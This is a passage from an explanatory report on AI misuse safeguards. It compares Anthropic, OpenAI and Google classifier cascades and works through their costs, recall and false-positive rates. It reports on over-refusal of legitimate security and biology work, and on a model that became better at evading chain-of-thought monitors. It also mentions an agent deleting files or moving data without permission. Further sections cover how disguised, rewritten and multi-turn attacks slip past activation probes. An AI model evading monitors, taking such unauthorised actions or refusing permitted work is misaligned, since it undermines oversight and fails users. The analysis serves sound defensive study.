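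The 5.5% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the safeguard processed real traffic but its verdicts did not affect users. The trial could therefore measure how often the safeguard would have intervened, but not how users would have responded, for example by rewording a blocked request until it went through.

### OpenAI's pause and second check

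OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 with two sets of checks that run side by side. The first set uses activation classifiers for what OpenAI calls higher-risk use cases. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, but not GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three.

Suppose Sol is writing a 600-token answer and the activation classifiers detect a suspicious pattern at token 240. The system pauses the text until the separate check either blocks the answer or lets it resume. If the answer resumes, the user sees only a delay. The user has already received the first 240 tokens, so the pause can withhold only the later ones.

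The pause lets OpenAI set the activation classifiers to react early, because a false alarm delays the answer but doesn't block it. The total delay matters in practice, since a programmer may not mind one short pause but would mind one every few lines. OpenAI's description of the design doesn't include the length of a typical pause or the share of pauses that end in a block.

The second set of checks covers all conversations with all three models. In this cascade, as in the payroll example, a fast topical classifier passes messages on sensitive subjects to the safety reasoner. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs both a topical classifier that reads activations and an updated version of the one it used for earlier models, and a flag from either sends the message to the safety reasoner. The safety reasoner also receives worrying conversations from the pause-and-check system.

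OpenAI's topical classifier therefore screens for subjects in which harm is possible, whereas Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges. A subject is usually easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, and an attacker has to disguise the whole topic to get past the classifier. The drawback is that a student revising for a biology exam gets the same second check as someone asking about a dangerous pathogen.

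When a safeguard wrongly blocks an answer, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can easily retry the prompt on a less capable model. This may be enough for a simple question, but it is less useful to someone who chose Sol because the task was hard. OpenAI added the option because the new safeguards can get in the way of harmless work. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but this figure does not show how many of the additional blocks were correct.

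### What changed with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, keeps the pause-and-check system and the two-tier review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a new misalignment monitor, which checks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files or transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before and between its actions.

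This monitor works asynchronously, reviewing what the model has done while the model keeps working. If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before continuing. When software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops, with no option to review the action and continue.

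An asynchronous check avoids delaying every step of a long task, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model may finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts. Coverage also depends on how customers connect to the model. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so the monitor can review them and send an alert but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI does not apply the monitor in an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

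OpenAI warns that the stricter setup can interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and long-running tasks done by an agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself.

The effect on security professionals is much larger. In tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under its standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders, according to OpenAI. Most of these blocks are deliberate, since OpenAI reserves such help for people it has verified, but they affect an unverified defender in the same way as a mistaken block.

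OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September. Both use the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. The commentator thezvi quotes several changes from their system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. At launch, it planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced cybersecurity refusals only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red. It also expanded misalignment monitoring.

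These changes concern refusals, access and misalignment, not the activation classifiers. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This matters for the new monitor, which reads the chain of thought. The new monitor may still be difficult to evade because it also has access to the model's actions, and thezvi thinks monitors with access to both can still catch some kinds of sabotage for now.

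### Google's two thresholds

Google DeepMind's cascade, which Kramár and colleagues tested on requests for help with cyberattacks, checks only the prompt. Its first stage is a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second is a prompted classifier, a general language model that receives instructions and the user's prompt, then replies with a verdict. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, it needs no special training. The team tried eight other versions of the instructions and found no significant improvement.

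Suppose the cascade's two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. The system accepts a prompt that scores 0.05 and flags one that scores 0.97 without running the language model. A prompt that scores 0.6 goes to the language model, whose output is final. Anthropic's system would instead send the prompt that scored 0.97 to its second classifier and average the two results.

Google's approach saves computation on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe's high-confidence errors. For example, a penetration tester whose legitimate request scores 0.95 gets no second check. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, which should make such false alarms rare for most users, though they are most likely in security work.

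Once the system flags a prompt, it can apply what the paper calls a misuse mitigation instead of answering as usual. Because the check needs only the prompt, the system can act before the user sees any text. But it cannot react to anything the model writes later, and the researchers describe probes on answers as an important direction for future work.

On prepared test sets, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it consulted Flash on about 8% of prompts, although the uncertainty was large. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but these results do not come from live use.

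### What a cascade costs

Running a comparably capable language model over every conversation could double the cost of a service, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + p·c2

where c1 is the cost of the first check, p is the share of cases it passes on, and c2 is the cost of the second check. It is convenient to express all costs as a percentage of the cost of generating the answer.

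Suppose the first check adds 0.1% overhead and sends 5% of cases to a second check, which adds 50% overhead to each case it examines. The total overhead is 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 2.6%, compared with 50% if the second check ran on everything. Almost all of the 2.6% comes from the second check, so a more selective first check can reduce the total even if it adds more overhead itself. A first check with ten times the overhead that sent on only 2% of cases would reduce the total to 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2%.

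The formula also explains why the linear probe saved Anthropic so much compute. If running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small language model in the earlier cascade took about 0.33 and the cases it passed on took another 0.10. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the 0.43 total, the same share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This eightfold reduction from the earlier cascade also matches the reported figure.

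For Google's cascade, consulting Flash on 8% of prompts should cost about one-twelfth as much as consulting it on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, that cascade would consult Flash on only about 2% of prompts, so the two results probably come from different threshold settings.

These calculations assume that the cases passed on are of average length. If they were four times the average length, 5% of cases would contain 20% of the text, and the overhead in the first example would rise from 2.6% to 10.1%. The share passed on also depends on who is using the model. If the first stage selects requests by topic, it might send nearly every request from a biotechnology company to the second check, bringing the overhead for that customer close to 50%.

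The formula does not include delay. A cascade that uses little compute on average can still cause long waits for the few users whose answers it pauses.

### What the first stage misses

In a strict cascade, the second stage sees only what the first passes on. Suppose 1,000 harmful exchanges arrive and the first stage flags 900. If the second stage confirms 95% of those, the system blocks 855. Even a perfect second stage would block only 900, because the other 100 never reach it. The recall of the whole system is

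r = r1 × r2

where r1 is the recall of the first stage and r2 is the recall of the second on the cases it receives.

The simplest remedy is to lower the first threshold. If the first stage then flagged 980 of the 1,000 and the second still confirmed 95%, the system would block 931. The first stage would also send more harmless traffic to the second. If p rose from 5% to 15%, the overhead in the earlier example would go from 2.6% to 7.6%.

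Anthropic took this approach in its first cascade, setting the threshold so that the small language model flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This works well against attacks like those Anthropic already knew about, but a new kind of attack might score lower. The combined score in the final system does not help with this, because the system calculates it only after the probe has sent an exchange to the next stage.

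A classifier that runs throughout an answer has more than one chance to detect harmful content. Anthropic's probe may give the prompt and the opening sentences a low score, then give a score above the threshold when the harmful part begins, so it can correct an early miss until the answer ends. Google's probe checks only the prompt, so it cannot correct a miss during the answer.

Google's upper threshold reduces a different kind of loss: attacks that the language model would miss. Suppose the probe gives 400 of the 1,000 harmful prompts a high score, 500 a middling one and 100 a low one, and the language model detects 90% of the attacks it checks. The cascade flags all 400 high-scoring prompts without using the language model, plus 450 of the middling ones, for a total of 850. If the language model had to confirm the high-scoring prompts as well, the cascade would flag only 360 of them, and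 the total would fall to 810. The 100 low-scoring prompts get through either way.

In OpenAI's design, either the activation classifiers or the topical classifiers can send a conversation to a second check, so it is not a strict cascade. If each route missed 10% of harmful conversations, 1% would escape both if the misses were independent, and 10% if both always missed the same conversations. On Sol and Terra, some of the topical classifiers also read activations, so an attack that changes those activations might affect both routes. The older topical classifier, which predates the activation classifiers, may give some protection against this.

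## Measuring what a safeguard catches and what it blocks by mistake

Developers have to choose a threshold for each check in a safeguard. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate requests. The number of legitimate requests blocked for each attack caught depends on how well the classifier separates the two and on how rare attacks are.

### Moving the threshold

Each row of the table applies a different threshold to the same invented classifier and the same 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier's logits for harmless and harmful exchanges follow normal distributions of equal width, with the harmful distribution centred about 4.6 standard deviations higher.

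| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 93 | 0.9% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 100 | 62 | 38% |

Raising the threshold is a good tradeoff at first. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 90,000 false positives but means missing six more attacks, or 15,000 false positives prevented for each additional attack missed. Lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% prevents only 50 for each additional attack missed.

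One way to choose a threshold is to fix a tolerable false positive rate and accept the resulting recall. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a limit of 0.1% on public chats. The threshold needs rechecking after a model update, which can shift the scores.

AUROC, the ranking measure that Oldfield and colleagues used, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 0.9994 for every row of the table, although the classifier misses 1% of attacks in the first row and 38% in the last. A developer who will accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1% uses only a thousandth of the range that AUROC averages over. Even if recall in that range rose from 0% to 100%, AUROC would increase by at most 0.001.

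The classifier with the higher AUROC can be useless in practice. Suppose classifier A scores 80% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and ranks the other 20% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Classifier B scores every harmful exchange above 95% of harmless ones but below the other 5%, which might be questions from working virologists. Its AUROC is 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, A catches about 80% of harmful exchanges and B catches none, because B would have to flag 5% of harmless exchanges before it flagged a harmful one.

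### Why most flags can be wrong

In the row with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. This is because the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 1 in 100,000 in this example.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

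odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

The odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999 before it is flagged. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800, which raises them to about 1 to 56. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but harmful exchanges are so rare that most flagged ones are still harmless.

Better recall barely increases the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100 attacks with the same false positive rate, only 2.0% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold while keeping 90% recall would raise the share to 15%. A higher base rate has an even larger effect. With 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, 64% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

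How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A mistaken block deprives a user of one answer, but a developer that banned accounts after one flag would mostly ban innocent people in this example. Waiting for several flags would reduce mistaken bans. If errors were independent, a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more. Errors are probably not independent, because a virologist whose questions set off the classifier once is likely to set it off again, so repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than these figures suggest.

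Developers also have to estimate the base rate, and rare events are hard to count. For the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic grader to look for violations of its content policies. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. A grader that wrongly flagged just 0.01% of harmless replies would add ten false positives per 100,000, more than the whole estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. Help with weapons is presumably much rarer than harassment.

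### Recall on OpenAI's difficult cases

Recall is hard to measure on live traffic because nobody knows which unflagged exchanges were harmful. In the example, ten missed attacks are among nearly 10 million unflagged exchanges. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those exchanges at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the attacks. Developers therefore measure recall on collections of cases they already believe to be harmful.

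OpenAI built a deliberately hard collection of cases for GPT-5.6. Some are borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic. Others come from the company's technical investigations team, which wanted to be sure the system would catch them. Synthetic examples cover behaviour that OpenAI was interested in but had not seen in use. Biology and cybersecurity specialists and OpenAI employees validated the cases. Recall on this collection was 87.7% for biology prompts, 89.7% for answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, it was 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. OpenAI does not say whether "overall" means caught at either point, or whether all three figures come from the same cases. If both are true, overall recall would have been about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity had the two checks missed cases independently. Instead, the checks would miss mostly the same cybersecurity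 cases. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the system would miss 251 at the prompt and 202 at the answer, and 194 would escape both. The answer check would catch only 57 of the 251 cases that the prompt check missed, or 23%, although it catches about 80% of all the cybersecurity cases. In biology, it would catch 71 of 123, or 58%.

One possible cause is that both checks depend on the same safety reasoner and the same written list of threats. If the list is unclear about some kind of security work, a second check against it will not resolve the ambiguity. The specialists and the reasoner may also interpret the policy differently in some borderline cases, and each of those cases would count as a miss at both checks.

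The hard selection probably makes recall look worse than it would be against ordinary misuse. It could also make recall look better, because a collection of known cases has few attacks that OpenAI has neither found nor imagined. The uncertainty in the recall figures depends on the number of cases, which OpenAI does not report alongside them. The 80.6% for cybersecurity would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way with 100 cases, and by about 2.5 with 1,000.

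OpenAI's tests of refusal training show how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts. In another, reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology prompts that attacker models had written specifically to defeat GPT models. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only one would badly misjudge the model.

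OpenAI's recall table has no false positive rate, so it cannot show how much legitimate work OpenAI gives up to reach these figures.

### Refusals in production traffic

In a month-long shadow deployment, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. At those rates, the new system would interrupt 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges, instead of 38,000. The sevenfold improvement is approximate because the two trials covered different models and periods, and because Anthropic has elsewhere described the 0.38 figure as an increase in refusals of harmless queries.

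A flag rate includes correct flags as well as mistakes:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When attacks are very rare, almost all of the flag rate comes from the second term, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the system's false positive rate. For the same reason, a flag rate is almost useless for estimating recall. The invented classifier with 90% recall flags 0.0509% of traffic, and it would still flag 0.0500% if it missed every attack.

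This is why Anthropic's 0.05% and OpenAI's 94.8% cannot be used to rank the two companies' safeguards. Anthropic's figure is a share of all traffic, nearly all of it harmless, while OpenAI's is a share of cases chosen for being harmful and difficult. The subjects also differ, since Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks. A fair comparison would need both error rates for both systems, on the same cases and at the thresholds each company uses.

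Anthropic's average could hide a much higher rate of false flags for a small group of users. As an extreme case, suppose that specialists in a sensitive field accounted for one exchange in 1,000 and received all the false flags. The system would then block half of their exchanges.

### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones

Most production traffic is easy to recognise as harmless. A more demanding test, such as Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark, uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. FORTRESS has over 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experienced red-teamers, 500 of them public. They cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial offences. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless partner on a similar topic. For example, the adversarial prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a particular crime, and its partner for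 a historical account of that crime. A model that reacts only to the topic will treat both the same way and get one of them wrong.

Every adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer gives usable help. Three language models answer these questions, and the majority decides. The risk score for one answer is the percentage of questions with a "yes", and the tested model's average risk score is the mean over all the adversarial prompts. A fourth language model checks how many of 500 harmless prompts the tested model refused. The table shows some of the results.

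| Model | Average risk score, out of 100 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 8.24, but the older results still show why it helps to pair the two measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of these models, but it refused about one harmless prompt in five. DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, harmful or harmless. Much of the difference between these two could come from how cautious they are, which is like a difference in threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than Claude 4 Opus on both measures, so it was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

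The risk score differs from a miss rate because a score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer gave a quarter of the help an attacker wanted. Scale AI also designed the benchmark to test models' answers to single prompts. Anyone could run the same pairs through a runtime safeguard, but 500 harmless prompts would be too few to check a false-flag rate as low as Anthropic's 0.05%. At that rate, the expected number of false flags is 0.25. Even flagging none of the 500 would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false flags.

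OpenAI reports one result that measures both correct and mistaken refusals by models with their safeguards in place. It comes from BioTIER, a test run by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which includes requests that a system should refuse and others that it should allow. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the first kind and allowed 99% of the second, while GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Astra therefore let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but wrongly refused nearly five times as many benign ones.

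A rough calculation can help distinguish greater caution from better judgement. If the scores behind these decisions followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the invented example, lowering Sol's threshold until it allowed only 95.3% of benign requests would have made it refuse about 86% of the other requests. Astra refused 82.9%, so a stricter threshold could account for the whole change on this test. However, real systems have several layers rather than a single threshold, and the result is sensitive to rounding in the 99% figure. BioTIER also counts answers without substance as refusals, and SecureBio has noted that the remaining answers vary considerably in risk.

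The results on OpenAI's own biology prompts, which it gave to the models without runtime safeguards, lead to a different conclusion. The share of severe prompts that got a safe response rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while the share of benign prompts answered without a needless refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. By the same calculation, making Sol cautious enough to match Astra's score on benign prompts would have raised its score on severe prompts to only about 97%. Astra's refusal training therefore seems to separate severe requests from benign ones better, at least on the kinds of prompt that OpenAI collects.

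OpenAI accepted a further loss of legitimate use with its GPT-6.2 models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened its default restrictions on higher-risk requests because the models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits some legitimate vulnerability research and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity tasks it permits. OpenAI also changed the models' refusal boundaries after the models proved less resistant to jailbreaks, which may reduce legitimate use as well. If a model has become worse at recognising disguised requests, refusing more often can restore recall, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.

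### Prompts, exchanges and conversations

All these rates also depend on whether a test counts a single prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation as one case. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 1% of harmless conversations with 20 exchanges and about 14% of harmless agent tasks with 300. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so fewer conversations are interrupted, but the affected users are blocked more often.

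Long conversations can also help the defender. If an attacker needs 50 harmful answers in a row, and a safeguard has only a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance that all 50 get through is about 1 in 70,000. OpenAI applies this reasoning to cybersecurity, arguing that the effort required rises exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for every turn. The calculation fails against a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on the first exchange will probably work on the next 49.

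Tests that use single prompts can miss attacks that develop gradually. Researchers at Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies with both single-prompt attacks and attacks over several turns. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks succeeded 8% to 88% of the time. The researchers concluded that the single-prompt rate is not a reliable guide to how a model will perform against an attacker who can adapt.

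Part of the gap comes from more attempts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in over 1,400 conversations, or about five per conversation. If each of five independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed 41% of the time. But more attempts alone would not change the models' ranking much, and the ranking did change. Cisco names Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast (with reasoning off) as models that did well against single prompts but were much weaker over a conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning cut its multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, so even a result for whole conversations applies only to the settings tested.

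Anthropic made a similar case against single-prompt tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026. Business Standard describes one example from it, in which a user preparing a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

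This rule is stricter than the one Anthropic used when testing its probes on earlier red-teaming exchanges, which counted a flag at any point in an answer as stopping the attack. An answer that gives dangerous instructions in its first half and triggers a flag in its second would pass the older test and fail the newer one. The stricter rule also makes results depend on conversation length. If a model has an independent 1% chance of answering inappropriately on each turn, it will fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations and 39% of fifty-turn ones, so two failure rates are comparable only if the conversations are about equally long.

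The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well, but it fails a person who needs sympathy and directions to human support. In cybersecurity, a model should withhold instructions for an attack but still explain how an organisation can protect itself. Anthropic therefore wants developers to test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

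Testers usually use another language model to grade the thousands of conversations in such tests. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that these judges can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. For instance, a judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. That mistake makes a safeguard's recall look higher than it is. Specific questions about each answer, like those in FORTRESS, should make the mistake less likely, but experts have to write a new set for every prompt, which is much harder when nobody knows in advance how a conversation will develop.

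## Why activation classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, updated models and deliberate evasion

An activation classifier that does well in a developer's tests can fail later for several unrelated reasons. A user may write something unlike the training examples. The developer may update the model, which changes the activations even for text the classifier has handled before. An attacker may search for wording that gets a low score. These failures need separate remedies. For instance, new training examples won't correct a threshold that no longer suits the updated model.

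### Long prompts, conversations and disguised requests

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini classifiers on several kinds of input that were rare or absent in training. Long prompts combined a request with whole codebases. Multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several messages. For the known jailbreaks, the team applied publicly available methods to its own attack prompts. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each attack prompt, and an automatic grader checked that it still led to a harmful answer. The table compares five activation classifiers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the text of the same prompts.

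| Test | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, moving average | Attention | Rolling means | AlphaEvolve design | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
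| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |

Better pooling largely solved the problem of length. It helped much less with conversations, where the rolling-means design missed about three times as many attacks as on short prompts. This may be partly because the training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short attack prompts.

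The linear probe with a moving average achieved its high recall on multi-turn attacks largely by flagging most security conversations, harmful or not, so it copes less well with unfamiliar attacks than its recall suggests. It flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations (last row). That figure is imprecise because the percentages imply a set of only 61 conversations, but the difference between 75% and 11% is too large to be chance.

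The attention and rolling-means classifiers each missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks but more than 40% of the attacks rewritten with new disguises. Only one of the 16 classifiers compared missed fewer than 2% of the known jailbreaks, and it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of the rewritten attacks, so the weakness isn't confined to classifiers that use activations.

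The rewriting test was milder than the term "adaptive" may suggest. The researchers first built an attacker model that had ten turns to improve each prompt and learned after every turn whether it had succeeded. Ten fresh attempts worked better than ten turns of improvement, so the final test used a single attempt per prompt. Optimising the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. If every prompt were equally easy to disguise, ten independent attempts at 26% would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since some prompts are harder to disguise than others. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

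Unfamiliar inputs can also come from accidental typing errors, which *Latent Undertow* (2026) examined. The model usually still understands the request, but its activations change sharply at the misspelt word, and the effect fades over the words that follow. The study reduced this effect by adding text after the user's message in a separate copy of the computation, which the user never sees.

### Detecting a topic instead of harm

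A classifier meant to recognise dangerous requests may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects instead. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all by hand.

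Schwarz trained a simple linear classifier on activations from each of five open models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data for each classifier was 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and Schwarz then set the threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 harmful requests. AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad test data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs.

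At their original thresholds, the classifiers made more serious errors than those AUROC figures suggest. They flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same classifiers flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A developer who relied on XSTest alone would therefore have missed the problem.

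Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But a harmless request about one topic often scored higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same 200 examples, made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

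The activations did contain the distinction that the original classifiers missed. In the three models where Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs, AUROC was at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. This suggests that the failure came largely from the original training data. Malicious requests and everyday instructions differ in topic as well as in harm, so a classifier can separate them by topic alone.

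The Gemini results also suggest that training data matters. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security requests in training. Their rolling-means classifier flagged 6.7% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks and missed 8.6% of short attacks. The two tests use different prompts, so the size of the difference means little.

Schwarz set criteria in advance for confirming the problem. Three of the five models met all of them, and the other two gave mixed results. The pairs are less closely matched than intended. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the individual labels, but judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72% of pairs.

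*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether classifiers take account of the rule they are supposed to enforce. "Compliance" here means following written regulations, such as data protection law, rather than a model giving in to a harmful request. For example, if a company keeps personal data for 400 days, a classifier should flag the case under a rule that requires deletion within 90 days but not under one that allows 500.

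An activation classifier separated violations from acceptable cases well across 20 areas of regulation, with an average AUROC of 0.952 on a small Llama model. Deleting the rule from the text or replacing it with one from an unrelated area gave 0.955. Deleting the case and keeping the rule reduced AUROC to 0.563. The classifier apparently responded to whether a case sounded like a violation.

To confirm this, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. Each case broke one rule in its set and obeyed the other, so neither the rule nor the case alone determined the answer. The original activation classifiers had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, as did the language models trained as text guards. Retraining an activation classifier on these sets raised its AUROC to at most 0.67. A general language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token and 0.849 when it could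 reason step by step, though the second result comes from a sample of only 40 sets.

The two audits give reason to doubt that a classifier will respond to a new line in a policy or to a user's stated authorisation just because that text is in its input, though neither audit measured the performance of a deployed misuse safeguard. A second check that reasons about the request may handle such cases better, but in a cascade it receives only the requests that the first stage passes on.

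### Updates that leave the threshold in the wrong place

A model update can make a classifier's threshold wrong without making the classifier worse at ranking requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public models. They trained a linear probe on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

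The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911 in that comparison, and it changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18.

The two measures can diverge like this because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations. The order stays the same, so AUROC does too. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the classifier flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

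Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In the second group of updates, Shire and Kim found that the new average and spread together accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 measurements. The average alone did so in 73%.

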